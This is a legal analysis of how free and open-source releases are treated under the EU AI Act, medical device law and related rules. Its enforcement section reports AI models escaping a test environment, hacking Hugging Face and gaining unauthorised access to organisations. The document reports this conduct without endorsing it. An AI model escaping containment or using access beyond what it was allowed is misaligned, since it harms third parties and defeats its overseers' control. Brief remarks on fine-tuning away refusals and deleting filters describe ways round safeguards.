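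If training the original model took 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so a modifier who retrains every parameter would need about a third as much data as the original developer used to reach it. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Writing an agent around the model involves no training, so it doesn't count toward the threshold.

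Modifiers often don't know how much computation the original model took. If they can't be expected to know and can't estimate it, the fallback threshold is one third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and one third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

| Original model | Modifier knows or can estimate its training computation | Modifier can't |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 operations, no systemic risk | 10^24 | about 3.3 × 10^22 |
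| 6 × 10^25 operations, systemic risk | 2 × 10^25 | about 3.3 × 10^24 |

The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. Someone who fine-tunes the first model with 10^23 operations is well under the main threshold if the model's developer has published its training compute. If that figure is unknown and can't be estimated, the same amount of fine-tuning is three times the fallback threshold. Open-weight developers can therefore spare modifiers much legal risk by publishing the figure.

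A modifier who crosses the threshold must document only the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified version counts as one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. In either case, the modifier is a provider under Article 3(3) only if they place the new model on the market, so a hobbyist's non-commercial upload raises the same argument as before.

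The computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of the danger the change creates. A short fine-tuning run that removes a model's refusals to help with weapons might use far less than a third of the original model's training computation. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computation threshold with an assessment of whether the change introduces or increases risk. The guidelines leave some room for this because they treat the one-third threshold as only an indication of a significant change. The Commission's FAQ is less flexible, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third.

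### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

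Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The requests went to more than 30 recipients, according to an Agence Europe report that Soares links to. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

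The first serious dispute concerns models that escaped during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

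Formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 December, the Commission still said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The legal dispute is over what triggers the Act's duties. Lawyers cited by Constantin think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. The Commission told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Under its guidelines, everything a provider later develops from that run is the same model. If one version is already on the market, the Commission can therefore argue that the duties extend to an unreleased version still in testing. That argument is weaker for an entirely new model that nobody outside the company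 has used. The Commission could also argue that the research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception is hard to apply to a test that was supposed to stay in a sealed environment.

OpenAI and Anthropic run commercial businesses, so their cases are unlikely to settle whether an upload by a hobbyist or university is a commercial activity. A ruling on unreleased versions could still affect open-weight developers. A company that posts one version of a systemic-risk model for free could have duties covering every later unreleased version it builds from the same training run.

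The Commission's strongest remedy would also work less well against open-weight models. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The developer of a hosted model can comply by switching it off, but the developer of an open-weight model can do little more than take down the download page.

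## What an open-source licence exempts under the EU AI Act

An open-source licence matters under the AI Act only if the Act applies to the release. A hobbyist who posts a model outside any commercial activity is not its provider, and so has no provider duties to be exempted from. A company that posts the same model to win customers is its provider, but the licence may exempt it from some duties. The exempted duties depend mainly on whether the company released a system or a model.

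### The exemption for systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless the developer supplies the system as a high-risk system or the system falls under the prohibitions in Article 5 or the transparency duties in Article 50.

Suppose the student gives her email-sorting agent to the accounting firm under an open-source licence and thereby puts it into service. The licence probably exempts her from the Act if the agent only moves messages into folders. She loses the exemption if she adds a feature that answers the firm's clients, because Article 50 then applies.

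Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output.

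Many useful agents, such as one that books a restaurant table by email or disputes a phone bill with the company's support staff, both interact with people and produce text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidelines, explains that such an agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the developer can't be sure whether the agent will deal with people, the agent must disclose this by default wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

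Another law firm, Reed Smith, notes that the guidelines distinguish open-source systems, which remain subject to Article 50, from open-source components such as models and tools. Under that distinction, a toolkit for building agents is probably a component, while an agent that a user can download and start is a system. The law firm William Fry adds that the Commission encourages model providers to build marking into their models even where Article 50 doesn't bind them.

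Article 50(1) concerns how the provider designs the system, so a developer whose open-source agent shows a disclosure notice by default has probably complied even if some users later delete the notice from the code. Reed Smith reports that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself trigger Article 50. This gives foreign developers some protection, but a developer in Toronto will find it hard to rely on if the download page is open to everyone, because European use is then easy to foresee.

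The exception for high-risk systems depends on the purpose the provider gives the system. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidance from May 2026 treats high-risk uses as intended if the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not rule them out. A free agent advertised for "any office task" may therefore be high-risk, because ranking job applicants is an office task. Its developer can make that classification less likely by clearly excluding such uses in the documentation. The exception has little effect for now, because the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment start on 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

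The Act has a narrower exemption for open-source developers whose work is used in someone else's high-risk system. Article 25(4) requires the provider of such a system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and other components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers who publish their tools or components under an open-source licence are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model.

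Read literally, this rule could require a developer who posts a general-purpose model for free to have an agreement with every company that builds a recruitment tool on it, including companies the developer has never heard of. The July amendments also made breaches punishable by a fine. It is doubtful that a developer "supplies" a model to a company that downloads it anonymously, but the wording doesn't settle the point.

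### The exemption for models

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) remove some duties for general-purpose models, but not others. The table is based on the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on these models.

| Provider's duty | Qualifying open-source model | Systemic-risk model under any licence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities (Article 53(1)(a)) | Exempt | Applies |
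| Give information to developers who build the model into their systems (Article 53(1)(b)) | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if established outside it (Article 54) | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law (Article 53(1)(c)) | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content (Article 53(1)(d)) | Applies | Applies |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model (Article 55) | Not applicable | Applies |

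The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption, both from recital 102. Openly licensed models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. Publishing a model's weights, architecture and usage information also makes the model highly transparent, so some of the required documentation is less necessary.

Two duties remain for open-source providers because a model's weights reveal little about its training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. Providers must still identify and respect reservations of rights, by which copyright owners opt their works out of data mining. The Commission doesn't require providers to retrain models that were on the market before August 2025 where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify any resulting gaps.

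The Commission states only that an open-source licence is not enough to exempt the provider of a systemic-risk model. This is probably because publishing the weights makes a model easier to study but does not reduce the danger from its capabilities.

A developer could also cross the systemic-risk threshold by accident. Developers sometimes merge existing models, for example by averaging their weights, and under the guidelines the computation used to train each one counts towards the merged model's total. If two open models each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, both are below the threshold of 10^25. A model that merges them counts as 1.2 × 10^25 and is above it, even though averaging the weights takes almost no computation. It is less clear whether the person who merged them is the provider of a new model, because the Commission's one-third test for modifications does not fit merging well.

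### Which licences qualify

Paragraphs 76 to 84 of the guidelines set out what the four rights in an open-source licence (access, use, modification and distribution) must include. Anyone must be able to obtain the model without payment or other restrictions, although the developer may verify users for safety or security if the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. The developer may not use intellectual property rights to restrict or charge for use. People must be free to modify the model and to distribute the original or their own version, though the developer can require later versions to carry the same or comparable terms.

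If one of these rights is missing, the provider loses the whole exemption. The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on passing the model or its components on
- a requirement for an additional licence above a certain number of users
- a requirement for separate commercial licences for specific uses

Bans on harmful uses are harder to classify. Paragraph 80 rules out any restriction on use except terms about attribution and distribution. But paragraph 84 allows licensors to restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

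Paragraph 84 presumably prevails because it is more specific. A clause against designing chemical weapons should then be acceptable, but a clause against competing with the developer should not. Either clause might still make the developer lose open-source status under the Cyber Resilience Act, even if the licence qualifies under the AI Act.

Besides a suitable licence, paragraphs 90 to 92 require the developer to publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information clearly enough for people to use and modify the model. The usage information must cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system. A developer who uploads only a file of weights would not qualify. The training data can stay private, but the developer must still publish the summary of it.

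### What counts as monetising a model

The exemption also requires that the developer does not monetise the model. The AI Act's test for this, in paragraphs 85 to 89 of the guidelines, resembles the one in the Cyber Resilience Act, where monetisation can turn an open-source release into a commercial supply. But under the AI Act, a release can be commercial even if the developer does not monetise the model. A company that posts a free model to attract customers to an optional paid service is probably a provider, but it can still qualify for the exemption.

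| Arrangement | Does the Commission treat it as monetisation? |
|---|---|
| Academics use the model free, but businesses or large users pay | Yes |
| Users must buy support, training or maintenance to get access | Yes |
| The provider hosts the model only on its own site, which charges for access or shows paid advertising | Yes |
| Users must provide personal data for purposes beyond the model's security | Yes |
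| The provider sells optional support for a freely usable model | No |
| The provider sells a premium version with extra features | No |
| One microenterprise, a very small business, charges another | No |

Advertising counts in the third case even if visitors pay nothing. The word "only" matters because many developers offer a hosted copy of a model that people can also download elsewhere. Paid access to the hosted copy should then be an optional service, which does not remove the developer's exemption.

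The guidelines are stricter on personal data than the Cyber Resilience Act, because they excuse only processing that is strictly limited to the model's security and brings no commercial gain. A developer who requires registration to download a model can probably check users' identities to prevent misuse, but adding their addresses to a marketing list would count as monetisation.

### Two licences compared

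Suppose two companies released similar models in 2026, each trained with 5 × 10^24 operations. Both posted the weights, a description of the architecture and a usage guide in a public repository, and sell access to a hosted copy. The first company used Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work for free if they keep the required notices and mark the files they change. The second wrote its own licence, which forbids use in weapons and requires any business with more than 100 million monthly users to sign a separate agreement.

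Only the first company qualifies for the exemption. The second is ruled out by its cap of 100 million users, even though hardly any licensee will ever reach it. The second company must keep technical documentation, give information to developers who build on the model and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. Dropping the user cap would probably be enough to gain the exemption, since the weapons clause fits paragraph 84. Both companies need a copyright policy and a training summary, with or without the exemption. If each had used 2 × 10^25 operations to train its model, neither would be exempt from any of these duties.

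### False claims of openness

The second company might still advertise its model as open source. Critics call this open-washing, because the developer gains the reputation and legal advantages of openness while keeping control over how others use the model. Meta, for example, described its Llama 3.1 models as open source in 2024, although the licence required businesses with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a user cap like this disqualifies a licence even if the developer calls the model open source.

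That addresses the label but not enforcement, because developers decide for themselves, at least initially, whether they qualify. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these prove insufficient. A developer who wrongly claimed the exemption would therefore probably face questions before a fine. The developer would also gain little from a false claim, since the exemption removes only three duties and never covers systemic-risk models.

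A better objection applies even to developers who meet every condition. In return for publishing the model, they don't have to keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested it and what their evaluations found, and none of this can be read from the weights. A company that makes hospital software can inspect a free model's architecture without learning which tests the developer ran or which ones the model failed.

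Defenders of the exemption can reply that open weights let outsiders run the model on their own cases and publish the results, which documentation alone does not allow. A small research group might also release nothing if it had to prepare the full documentation. This is a good reason to exempt such groups from appointing a representative or writing an integration manual. It is less convincing for evaluation results, because a developer who has tested a model already has them and could publish them with little extra work.

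### The ban on intimate images and child abuse material

An open-source licence does not exempt an AI system from the prohibitions in Article 5. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added a ban on AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

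Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people, reach users through their services.

A provider can break the ban in two ways. One is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to produce the prohibited material. The other is to supply a system, whatever its intended purpose, that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the material from being produced and to correct misuse. This second route applies only if the system's design, training or features make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification. The law firm Paul Weiss reads the ban as extending to general-purpose generative AI without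 reasonable safeguards.

Free image tools are likely to test the rule on safeguards. In July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven of the top nine undressed a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Only 3% of the tools the group audited had any moderation. If one plain request is enough, the outcome is clearly foreseeable and reproducible.

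The ban applies only to AI systems, but they don't have to be apps. This weakens AI Forensics' argument that the ban would miss the point because such tools need not be apps. A web page that runs an image model for visitors is an AI system, but a bare file of weights is not.

Recital 12 of the amending regulation lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. If people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, considering "its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". This wording appears to allow for the fact that the developer of a downloadable image generator can do little more than publish a fixed version, withdraw the old one and warn users.

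Open-source developers get no equivalent allowance for preventing misuse, although preventive measures must also be reasonable for the specific system. Prevention is difficult because users can often disable a separate filter by deleting a few lines of code. Safeguards must account for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, so a removable filter may not be adequate on its own. Cleaning the training data or training the model to refuse would be safer.

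Fine-tuning a model to undo its refusals looks more like a significant modification, but the regulation doesn't define that term. The Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for the ban, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

Free distribution is even harder for tools intended for consensual intimate images. Under recital 12, the provider's safeguards should include distributing the tool in a way that helps to reliably collect and prove the depicted person's consent, and an anonymous download offers no obvious way to do that.

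Even this ban depends on the Act's usual triggers for providers, which are placing a system on the market or putting it into service. Someone who posts a nudification tool on a public site and earns nothing from it could argue that he has done neither. An authority could reply that regular releases or a link to a paid service made the supply commercial.

Private users may also fall outside the ban, because the regulation prohibits use only by deployers, and purely personal users are not deployers. Stanciuc reads the ban more broadly, writing that it covers anyone who uses an app to make such images. Recital 15 still allows prosecution under criminal law, which is the more likely route against a person who makes these images at home.

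## Medical products and software given away free

Medical product law applies only to things with a medical purpose, so the question of purpose comes before the question of whether a sale or supply triggers the law. The insulin program has a medical purpose at any price, because estimating a dose is part of treating diabetes. A general chatbot that will estimate a dose when asked may not have a medical purpose, even if it costs $200 a month.

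### Intended purpose

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a listed medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. That intention is determined from what the manufacturer says on the label and in the instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. Recital 19 adds that general-purpose software is not a medical device even when a hospital uses it. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), the Court of Justice similarly held under the older rules that equipment for recording human brain activity was a medical device only if its manufacturer intended it for a medical purpose.

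In the United States, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers articles "intended for use" in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In *United States v. Marschall* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that intended use is judged objectively, by how an article is likely to be used given its features and labelling. The case concerned drugs, but the Act defines devices in very similar words. A developer who labelled the insulin program "for education only" would therefore struggle in an American court, because the only likely use of a program that turns a photograph of dinner into units of insulin is to choose a dose.

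The objective test is riskier for chatbot suppliers than the European one, because many people ask chatbots about their symptoms and a prosecutor could call that a likely use. The better reading is probably that a product with thousands of uses is not "intended" for treatment just because people ask it medical questions, as long as its supplier doesn't promote it for that.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, relaxed its policy on health software in January 2026 by revising two guidance documents. One covers software that gives recommendations to health professionals who can check the reasoning themselves. Congress removed much of this software from the device definition in 2016. The FDA now also generally doesn't enforce the device rules against such software when it offers a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate. The other document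 covers low-risk wellness products, such as apps that encourage healthy eating. Neither applies to the insulin program, since patients use it directly and an error can put them in hospital. Both policies depend on a product's purpose and risk, so the FDA treats free and paid products the same.

This can leave a small, carefully described dosing app under heavier regulation than a chatbot that answers the same question. The usual defence of this difference is that a developer can test software against one stated purpose but can't run a clinical study for everything a user might type. A company that advertises its chatbot as a diabetes assistant has stated a purpose, so it can't rely on that argument.

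### Four triggers in one statute

Once a product counts as a drug or device, free supply avoids some of the American Act's duties and not others.

| Rule | Trigger | Does free supply avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sending out adulterated or misbranded goods | Introduction into interstate commerce | Not on the wording |
| Ban on adulterating or misbranding goods after they have crossed a state line | Doing so while the goods are "held for sale" | Yes, in a wholly non-commercial setting |
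| Duty to register a place of manufacture | Manufacturing drugs or devices | Not on the wording |
| Duty to notify the FDA before launching a device | Introduction into interstate commerce "for commercial distribution" | Probably, if nobody holds or offers the device for sale |

The U.S. Code's *Registration of producers of drugs or devices* requires anyone who starts making drugs or devices in an establishment they own or operate to register immediately. People who make them solely for research, teaching or chemical analysis, "and not for sale", are exempt. A volunteer who makes devices for patients to use isn't making them solely for those purposes, so she would not be exempt even if she charged nothing.

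The duty to register may be narrower in practice. The FDA's *Electronic Drug Registration and Listing Instructions* give drug manufacturers five days to register after introducing a drug into commercial distribution, which links the duty more closely to trade than the statute does. For devices, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* describes an establishment as "a place of business", which may not include a volunteer's bedroom.

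Premarket notification is a filing in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. Anyone required to register must file it at least 90 days before introducing a device into interstate commerce for commercial distribution. The Code of Federal Regulations defines commercial distribution as any distribution of a device "held or offered for sale", with exceptions such as transfers within a corporate group and approved clinical investigations. The filing requirement is therefore tied to sale, though "commercial distribution" sounds broader.

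The ban on sending out goods applies only if they are adulterated or misbranded, and a device can be misbranded simply because its maker didn't file a required notification. If a maker doesn't have to file for a device it gives away free, the lack of a notification doesn't make that device misbranded.

The ban can still apply on other grounds. A device with false or misleading labelling is misbranded whether or not anyone paid for it. Labelling includes written material that accompanies the product, which for software could well mean the instructions on the download page. The Act also treats a device in class III, the highest-risk group, as adulterated if it lacks a required approval. *Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery* (Downey, Quigley and colleagues, 2023) explains that a device with no existing equivalent normally starts in class III. Somebody who gives away a new kind of device could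 therefore break the ban even if no notification was due.

### A home-made drug and "held for sale"

The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit directly considered a free medical product in *United States v. Geborde* (2002). Lindley Geborde, 25, moved to Yucca Valley, California, in 1995 and became popular with local teenagers. Outside one teenager's home, he made the drug GHB by mixing an industrial solvent in a bucket with sodium hydroxide, an ingredient of drain cleaner. He kept the drug in unlabelled containers such as water bottles and milk jugs.

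Geborde gave the drug to his young friends on seven occasions, usually at parties, and told one of them that it was "good for you". Fifteen-year-old Lucas Bielat died. Geborde never sold the drug or offered to sell it.

A state court convicted him of manslaughter. GHB was not yet a controlled substance, so federal prosecutors couldn't use the ordinary drug laws. They instead charged him under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act with one count of running an unregistered drug manufacturing facility and seven counts of misbranding a drug held for sale. The jury convicted him on all eight counts and found that he had intended to defraud or mislead, which made each offence a felony. The judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

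On appeal, the government argued, as the trial judge had told the jury, that "held for sale" meant held for anything except the producer's own consumption. It relied on older cases about eggs that a bakery meant to use rather than resell, lenses that a laboratory sterilised for their manufacturer, and drugs that prisons used for executions. The Ninth Circuit replied that everyone in the "held for sale" cases it knew of was in the business of distributing or handling the product. It had found no case that applied the phrase to an individual who gave away something home-made in a wholly non-commercial setting.

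The court thought that "held for sale" plainly refers to a sale. Even if the phrase were ambiguous, a court would have to resolve the ambiguity in the defendant's favour, because due process requires fair notice of what is criminal. Prosecutors didn't have to prove an actual sale, only that Geborde held the drug in order to sell it, but they had proved neither. He was entitled to acquittal on all seven counts.

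The fair-notice argument is weaker outside criminal law. The FDA can also ask a court to stop a violation or seize goods, and in those cases judges don't have to resolve every ambiguity against the government. The court's reading of "sale" would be easier to apply there.

Geborde was still convicted of failing to register, which he conceded he had failed to do. The court reduced this count from a felony to a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine, because prosecutors had shown that he misled his friends about the drug but not that he meant to mislead anyone by failing to register. Given his concession, the court never decided whether a person who gives away everything he makes has to register at all.

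By the time of the ruling, the gap for GHB had closed. GHB had been a controlled substance since March 2000, and federal law bans distributing controlled substances whether or not anyone pays.

### Commercial settings and interstate shipping

*Geborde* protects people acting outside business, but it takes little commercial activity to lose that protection. In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Kaplan* (2016), Nevada urologist Michael Kaplan had reused plastic needle guides, labelled for single use, in prostate biopsies. Federal agents estimated that he used 51 guides for 123 procedures over three months. Kaplan argued that he had not held the guides for sale because his patients never took ownership of them.

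The court disagreed. It reasoned that patients who paid for a biopsy were also paying for the products used in it, and that Kaplan was "a commercial actor in a commercial setting, using a commercial product". It read *Geborde* as a decision about whether a transaction is commercial, and said that a sale in the strict sense was not required.

A company that offers a free dosing app to win customers for its glucose sensor is much closer to Kaplan than to Geborde. Nobody buys the app, but the company is a commercial actor in a commercial setting. The company would be unwise to rely only on the app being free.

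*Kaplan* is less helpful on clinics that use free software. The court considered it "particularly critical" that each guide was disposable and was consumed in treating a patient. It left open whether "held for sale" covers general equipment, such as an MRI machine, or donated services. Treating a patient doesn't use up software, so a free AI dosing tool that a clinic runs on paying patients is more like the MRI machine. A volunteer clinic that charges its patients nothing would raise both open questions. The FDA Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Confounds Practice of Medicine and Off-Label Use Issues* complained that the court had passed up a chance to write a well-reasoned opinion in an area with little case law.

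Neither ruling narrows the ban on sending misbranded goods into interstate commerce, because that ban doesn't contain the words "held for sale". Richard Marschall, the defendant in the 2023 case, was a former naturopath with an earlier conviction under the Act. In March 2020 he promoted two products on Facebook as protection against infections, including COVID-19. He mailed a $140 kit from Washington State to an undercover FDA agent in California. The instructions in the kit gave him a professional title he could no longer use. The jury found that the labelling was false or misleading and that the products were missing from a required list.

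The Ninth Circuit upheld Marschall's conviction without requiring proof that he knew the products were misbranded. A first offence is a misdemeanour, and the Supreme Court held in 1943 that it requires no such knowledge. A repeat offence is a felony, but Marschall's earlier conviction had given him ample notice that he was working in a heavily regulated field.

Read literally, the ban could make it a crime for a volunteer to post free device software with misleading instructions, even if she believes they are accurate. That goes further than *Marschall*, where the defendant charged for his kit. Her lawyer could draw on *Geborde* to argue that "commerce" implies trade and that an ordinary volunteer has had no fair notice. The argument has some force, but the Act's ban on passing on misbranded goods expressly covers unpaid delivery, so Congress evidently had free supply in mind when it wrote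 these bans.

### Do-it-yourself insulin systems

Volunteers have shared insulin software with strangers for more than a decade. An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, uses an algorithm to adjust the dose from an insulin pump based on readings from a glucose sensor. Loop, an iPhone app, runs its algorithm every five minutes, according to Endocrine Today (2018). It predicts the user's glucose from the carbohydrates they have eaten and the insulin they have received, then adjusts the pump to keep glucose near a target.

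People with diabetes and their families began building their own automated insulin delivery systems in the early 2010s because they were tired of waiting for commercial ones. The OpenAPS project followed in 2015, and the phone apps AndroidAPS and Loop came later. About 1,500 people used the three systems in 2019, according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*.

Users of these projects built their own systems rather than receiving finished devices. OpenAPS published a reference design, a working open-source implementation and documentation for users to work from. The OpenAPS documentation gives "very good reasons why this isn't a single downloadable script", mainly that users have to learn to test and monitor every part. Loop users also have to build the app from its source code.

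*Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* also explains that the FDA does not regulate OpenAPS because it is not commercially available and everyone who wants it must build it. That explanation fits premarket notification, which depends on commercial distribution. It fits the ban on interstate introduction less well, because the code crosses state lines whenever someone in another state downloads it.

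The volunteers' best answer is that they published instructions and parts, and each patient made the device. This is more persuasive for OpenAPS, which users originally set up on a small dedicated computer, than for an app whose code is essentially complete before the user builds it. *Open source automated insulin delivery* (Oliver, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) describes the legal framework for these systems as undefined, which seems more accurate than calling them unregulated.

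The FDA did not try to stop the projects. In 2016 Courtney Lias, who ran the responsible FDA division, told diabetes educators that the agency was monitoring the trend. "As they go toward a larger community, we see that the risk is raised," she said, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA official*. An Electronic Design article from the same year noted that anyone selling such a system would come under the agency's jurisdiction.

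The Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019) reports that the FDA issued a public warning in May 2019 after a patient accidentally overdosed on insulin. The patient had combined an unauthorised dosing system with a glucose monitor that the FDA described as illegally marketed. The agency accused manufacturers of illegal marketing, but it only advised patients to talk to their doctors and use devices it had reviewed, and it didn't mention the people who shared the code.

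That silence is weak evidence of the FDA's legal view, because an agency with limited staff might leave unpaid volunteers alone even if it thought they were breaking the law.

The position changed when an organisation wanted to supply a finished app. Tidepool, a non-profit founded by the father of a child with diabetes, began work in 2018 on a regulated version of Loop for people who didn't want to build their own. The FDA cleared it in January 2023. *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop following clearance* (Downey, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023) describes how Tidepool obtained clearance. The FDA had already authorised a similar algorithm, Tandem's Control-IQ, as a medium-risk device, so Tidepool only had to show that its app was substantially equivalent. The earlier authorisation required makers of later devices of this type to supply clinical evidence, and Tidepool submitted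 an observational study. According to MedTech Dive, the study's participants used the do-it-yourself app.

Clearance limited Tidepool Loop to pumps that the FDA had cleared for use with it, and in late 2023 there were none. The first, Sequel's twiist, reached American patients in 2025. Tidepool also needs a new clearance before it makes any significant change to the algorithm in its app, but a patient can download the code from GitHub, change how it calculates doses and start using it the same day.

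Tidepool's decision to seek clearance doesn't prove that a free app from a non-profit would have needed it. But Tidepool planned to distribute a supported app through Apple's store and work with pump companies, which is hard to call wholly non-commercial.

The do-it-yourself systems have continued alongside the cleared one. *Open Source AID Systems Comparisons and Basic Set Up*, a guide from the diabetes educators' association ADCES, lists four, including a newer app called Trio. *Balancing continuity of care and liability concerns* (Elezzabi, 2025) describes a Canadian pharmacy's worries about liability when a patient used a do-it-yourself system.

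### The EU's medical device rules

The Medical Device Regulation uses the standard EU definition of making available on the market, so supply must be commercial but can be free. Its second trigger is putting into service, which happens when the final user first receives the device "as being ready for use" on the Union market for its intended purpose. Unlike the AI Act's definition of putting into service, this one doesn't mention the supplier's own use.

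The words "ready for use" help the do-it-yourself projects, because source code that a patient must compile, install and connect to a pump is arguably not ready. An installable app that a volunteer emails to a friend probably is. As under the AI Act, the volunteer's lack of a commercial purpose may not protect her, though she could argue that she isn't marketing the app under her own name or trademark.

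Downey and colleagues conclude that Tidepool Loop would probably be in the EU's highest risk class, because a dosing error can kill, whereas Great Britain's older rules would put it one class lower. A private assessment body would have to examine the app and its clinical evidence before launch. To rely on data from a similar high-risk device, Tidepool would need a contract giving it access to the other manufacturer's full technical documentation, and few volunteer projects could get such a contract.

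Article 5(5) exempts a health institution in the EU, such as a hospital, from most of the Regulation when it makes a device and uses it only in-house. The device must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements. The institution needs a quality management system and must document how it designed and made the device. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance, and saving money is not one of the listed grounds.

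A hospital might use this exception to adapt the free insulin program for an unusual group of patients. If it sold or gave its version to another hospital, it would lose the exception and the full rules would apply, because the device must not pass to another legal entity. The exception doesn't cover patients who build a system at home, since they are not health institutions.

The Regulation also covers software that nobody downloads. Under Article 6(2), a device that isn't placed on the market must still comply if someone uses it, in the context of a commercial activity, to provide an online diagnostic or therapeutic service to people in the EU, even for free. If a company runs the insulin program on its own servers and earns money from advertising beside the results, the program must meet the same requirements as a paid app, even if the company is in Toronto. A student who hosts the same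 page as a hobby has a good argument that Article 6(2) doesn't apply, but adding the advertisements would weaken it.

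## Driver-assistance software and consumer goods given away free

Unlike the volunteers behind the insulin projects, who shared their software because patients wanted it, George Hotz shared his partly to avoid a regulator. His company, comma.ai, makes driver-assistance equipment that owners add to ordinary cars. In 2016 he cancelled a paid product after a letter from the US vehicle safety agency, then gave the technology away on the theory that the agency had no power over a product nobody sold.

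### The comma one and the special order

Hotz launched the comma one in September 2016 as a $999 kit. *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit* (Crowe, 2016) reproduces the company's argument that the kit was legal. Comma.ai said the kit would steer within a lane and keep pace with the car ahead, and that the latest Honda Civic could already do both, but less well. Because the kit added "no new functionality", the company argued, it should be legal wherever Honda's systems were. Drivers still had to pay attention and could take back control by pressing either pedal.

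On 27 October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets and enforces US vehicle safety standards, sent Hotz a letter and a special order (a formal demand for information). In a later special order to Tesla, NHTSA warned of fines of up to $22,992 a day for failing to answer fully, and of prison for falsifying answers.

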